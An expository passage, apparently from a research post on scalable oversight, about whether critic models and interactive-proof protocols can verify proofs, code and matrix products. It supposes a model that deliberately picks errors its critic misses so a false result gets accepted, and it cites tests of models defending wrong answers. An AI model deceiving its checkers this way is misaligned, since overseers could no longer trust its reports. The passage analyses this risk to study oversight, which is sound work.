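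The opposite reading is that proofs are unusually hard to check. Ravi and colleagues partly support this by pointing out that even expert reviewers can miss an omitted case or a nonexistent lemma in a plausible proof. They do not compare mathematics with other fields, so the rest of the argument is not backed by measurements. One gap can invalidate an entire proof, whereas a report with one weak paragraph may still be useful. People can also run a program or wait to see whether a plan works, but they cannot test a prose proof in these ways. On this view, critics may do better on much ordinary work than on doctoral-level proofs.

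Evidence from code gives this reading only limited support. Being able to run a program helps in checking it, but in Iyengar's comparison 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the original tests, and plans often take years to fail. Both readings could be right about different kinds of work. Proofs may be harder to check than a spreadsheet with known totals and easier than a forecast.

Theoretical results have a similar limit. In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a much stronger prover and will almost certainly reject a false claim. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* explains that the classical results do not directly cover computations that include a function nobody can inspect, such as human judgement. Newer protocols allow such functions but still assume that the checker has a description of the task. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) lists as an open problem the case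 where people cannot describe how to do the task they give the model.

The other difference is that the errors in ProcessBench, Hard2Verify and AdvancedMathBench come from honest attempts to solve the problem. A model trying to get a false result accepted could choose its errors, and it would choose the kinds that critics miss. A critic's average rejection rate does not limit how often such a model would succeed.

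Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) write in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a checker would need an upper limit on how often a false claim passes, and that the limit must hold whatever the other side does. Some tasks provide such a limit, such as checking a model's claim that C is the product of two large matrices, A and B. The checker picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less work than multiplying the matrices. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, however the model chose C. A wrong product therefore passes ten independent checks less than once in a thousand times.

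Repeated critiques of a prose proof offer no such guarantee, because a critic tends to miss the same flaws each time, whereas a Lean proof does offer one for the formal statement. When Zhang and colleagues simulated their kind of review with language models in both roles, answers that the checker accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. In two tests, the checker rejected most of the wrong answers that a model deliberately defended, but that result is an average over the arguments that one model happened to make.
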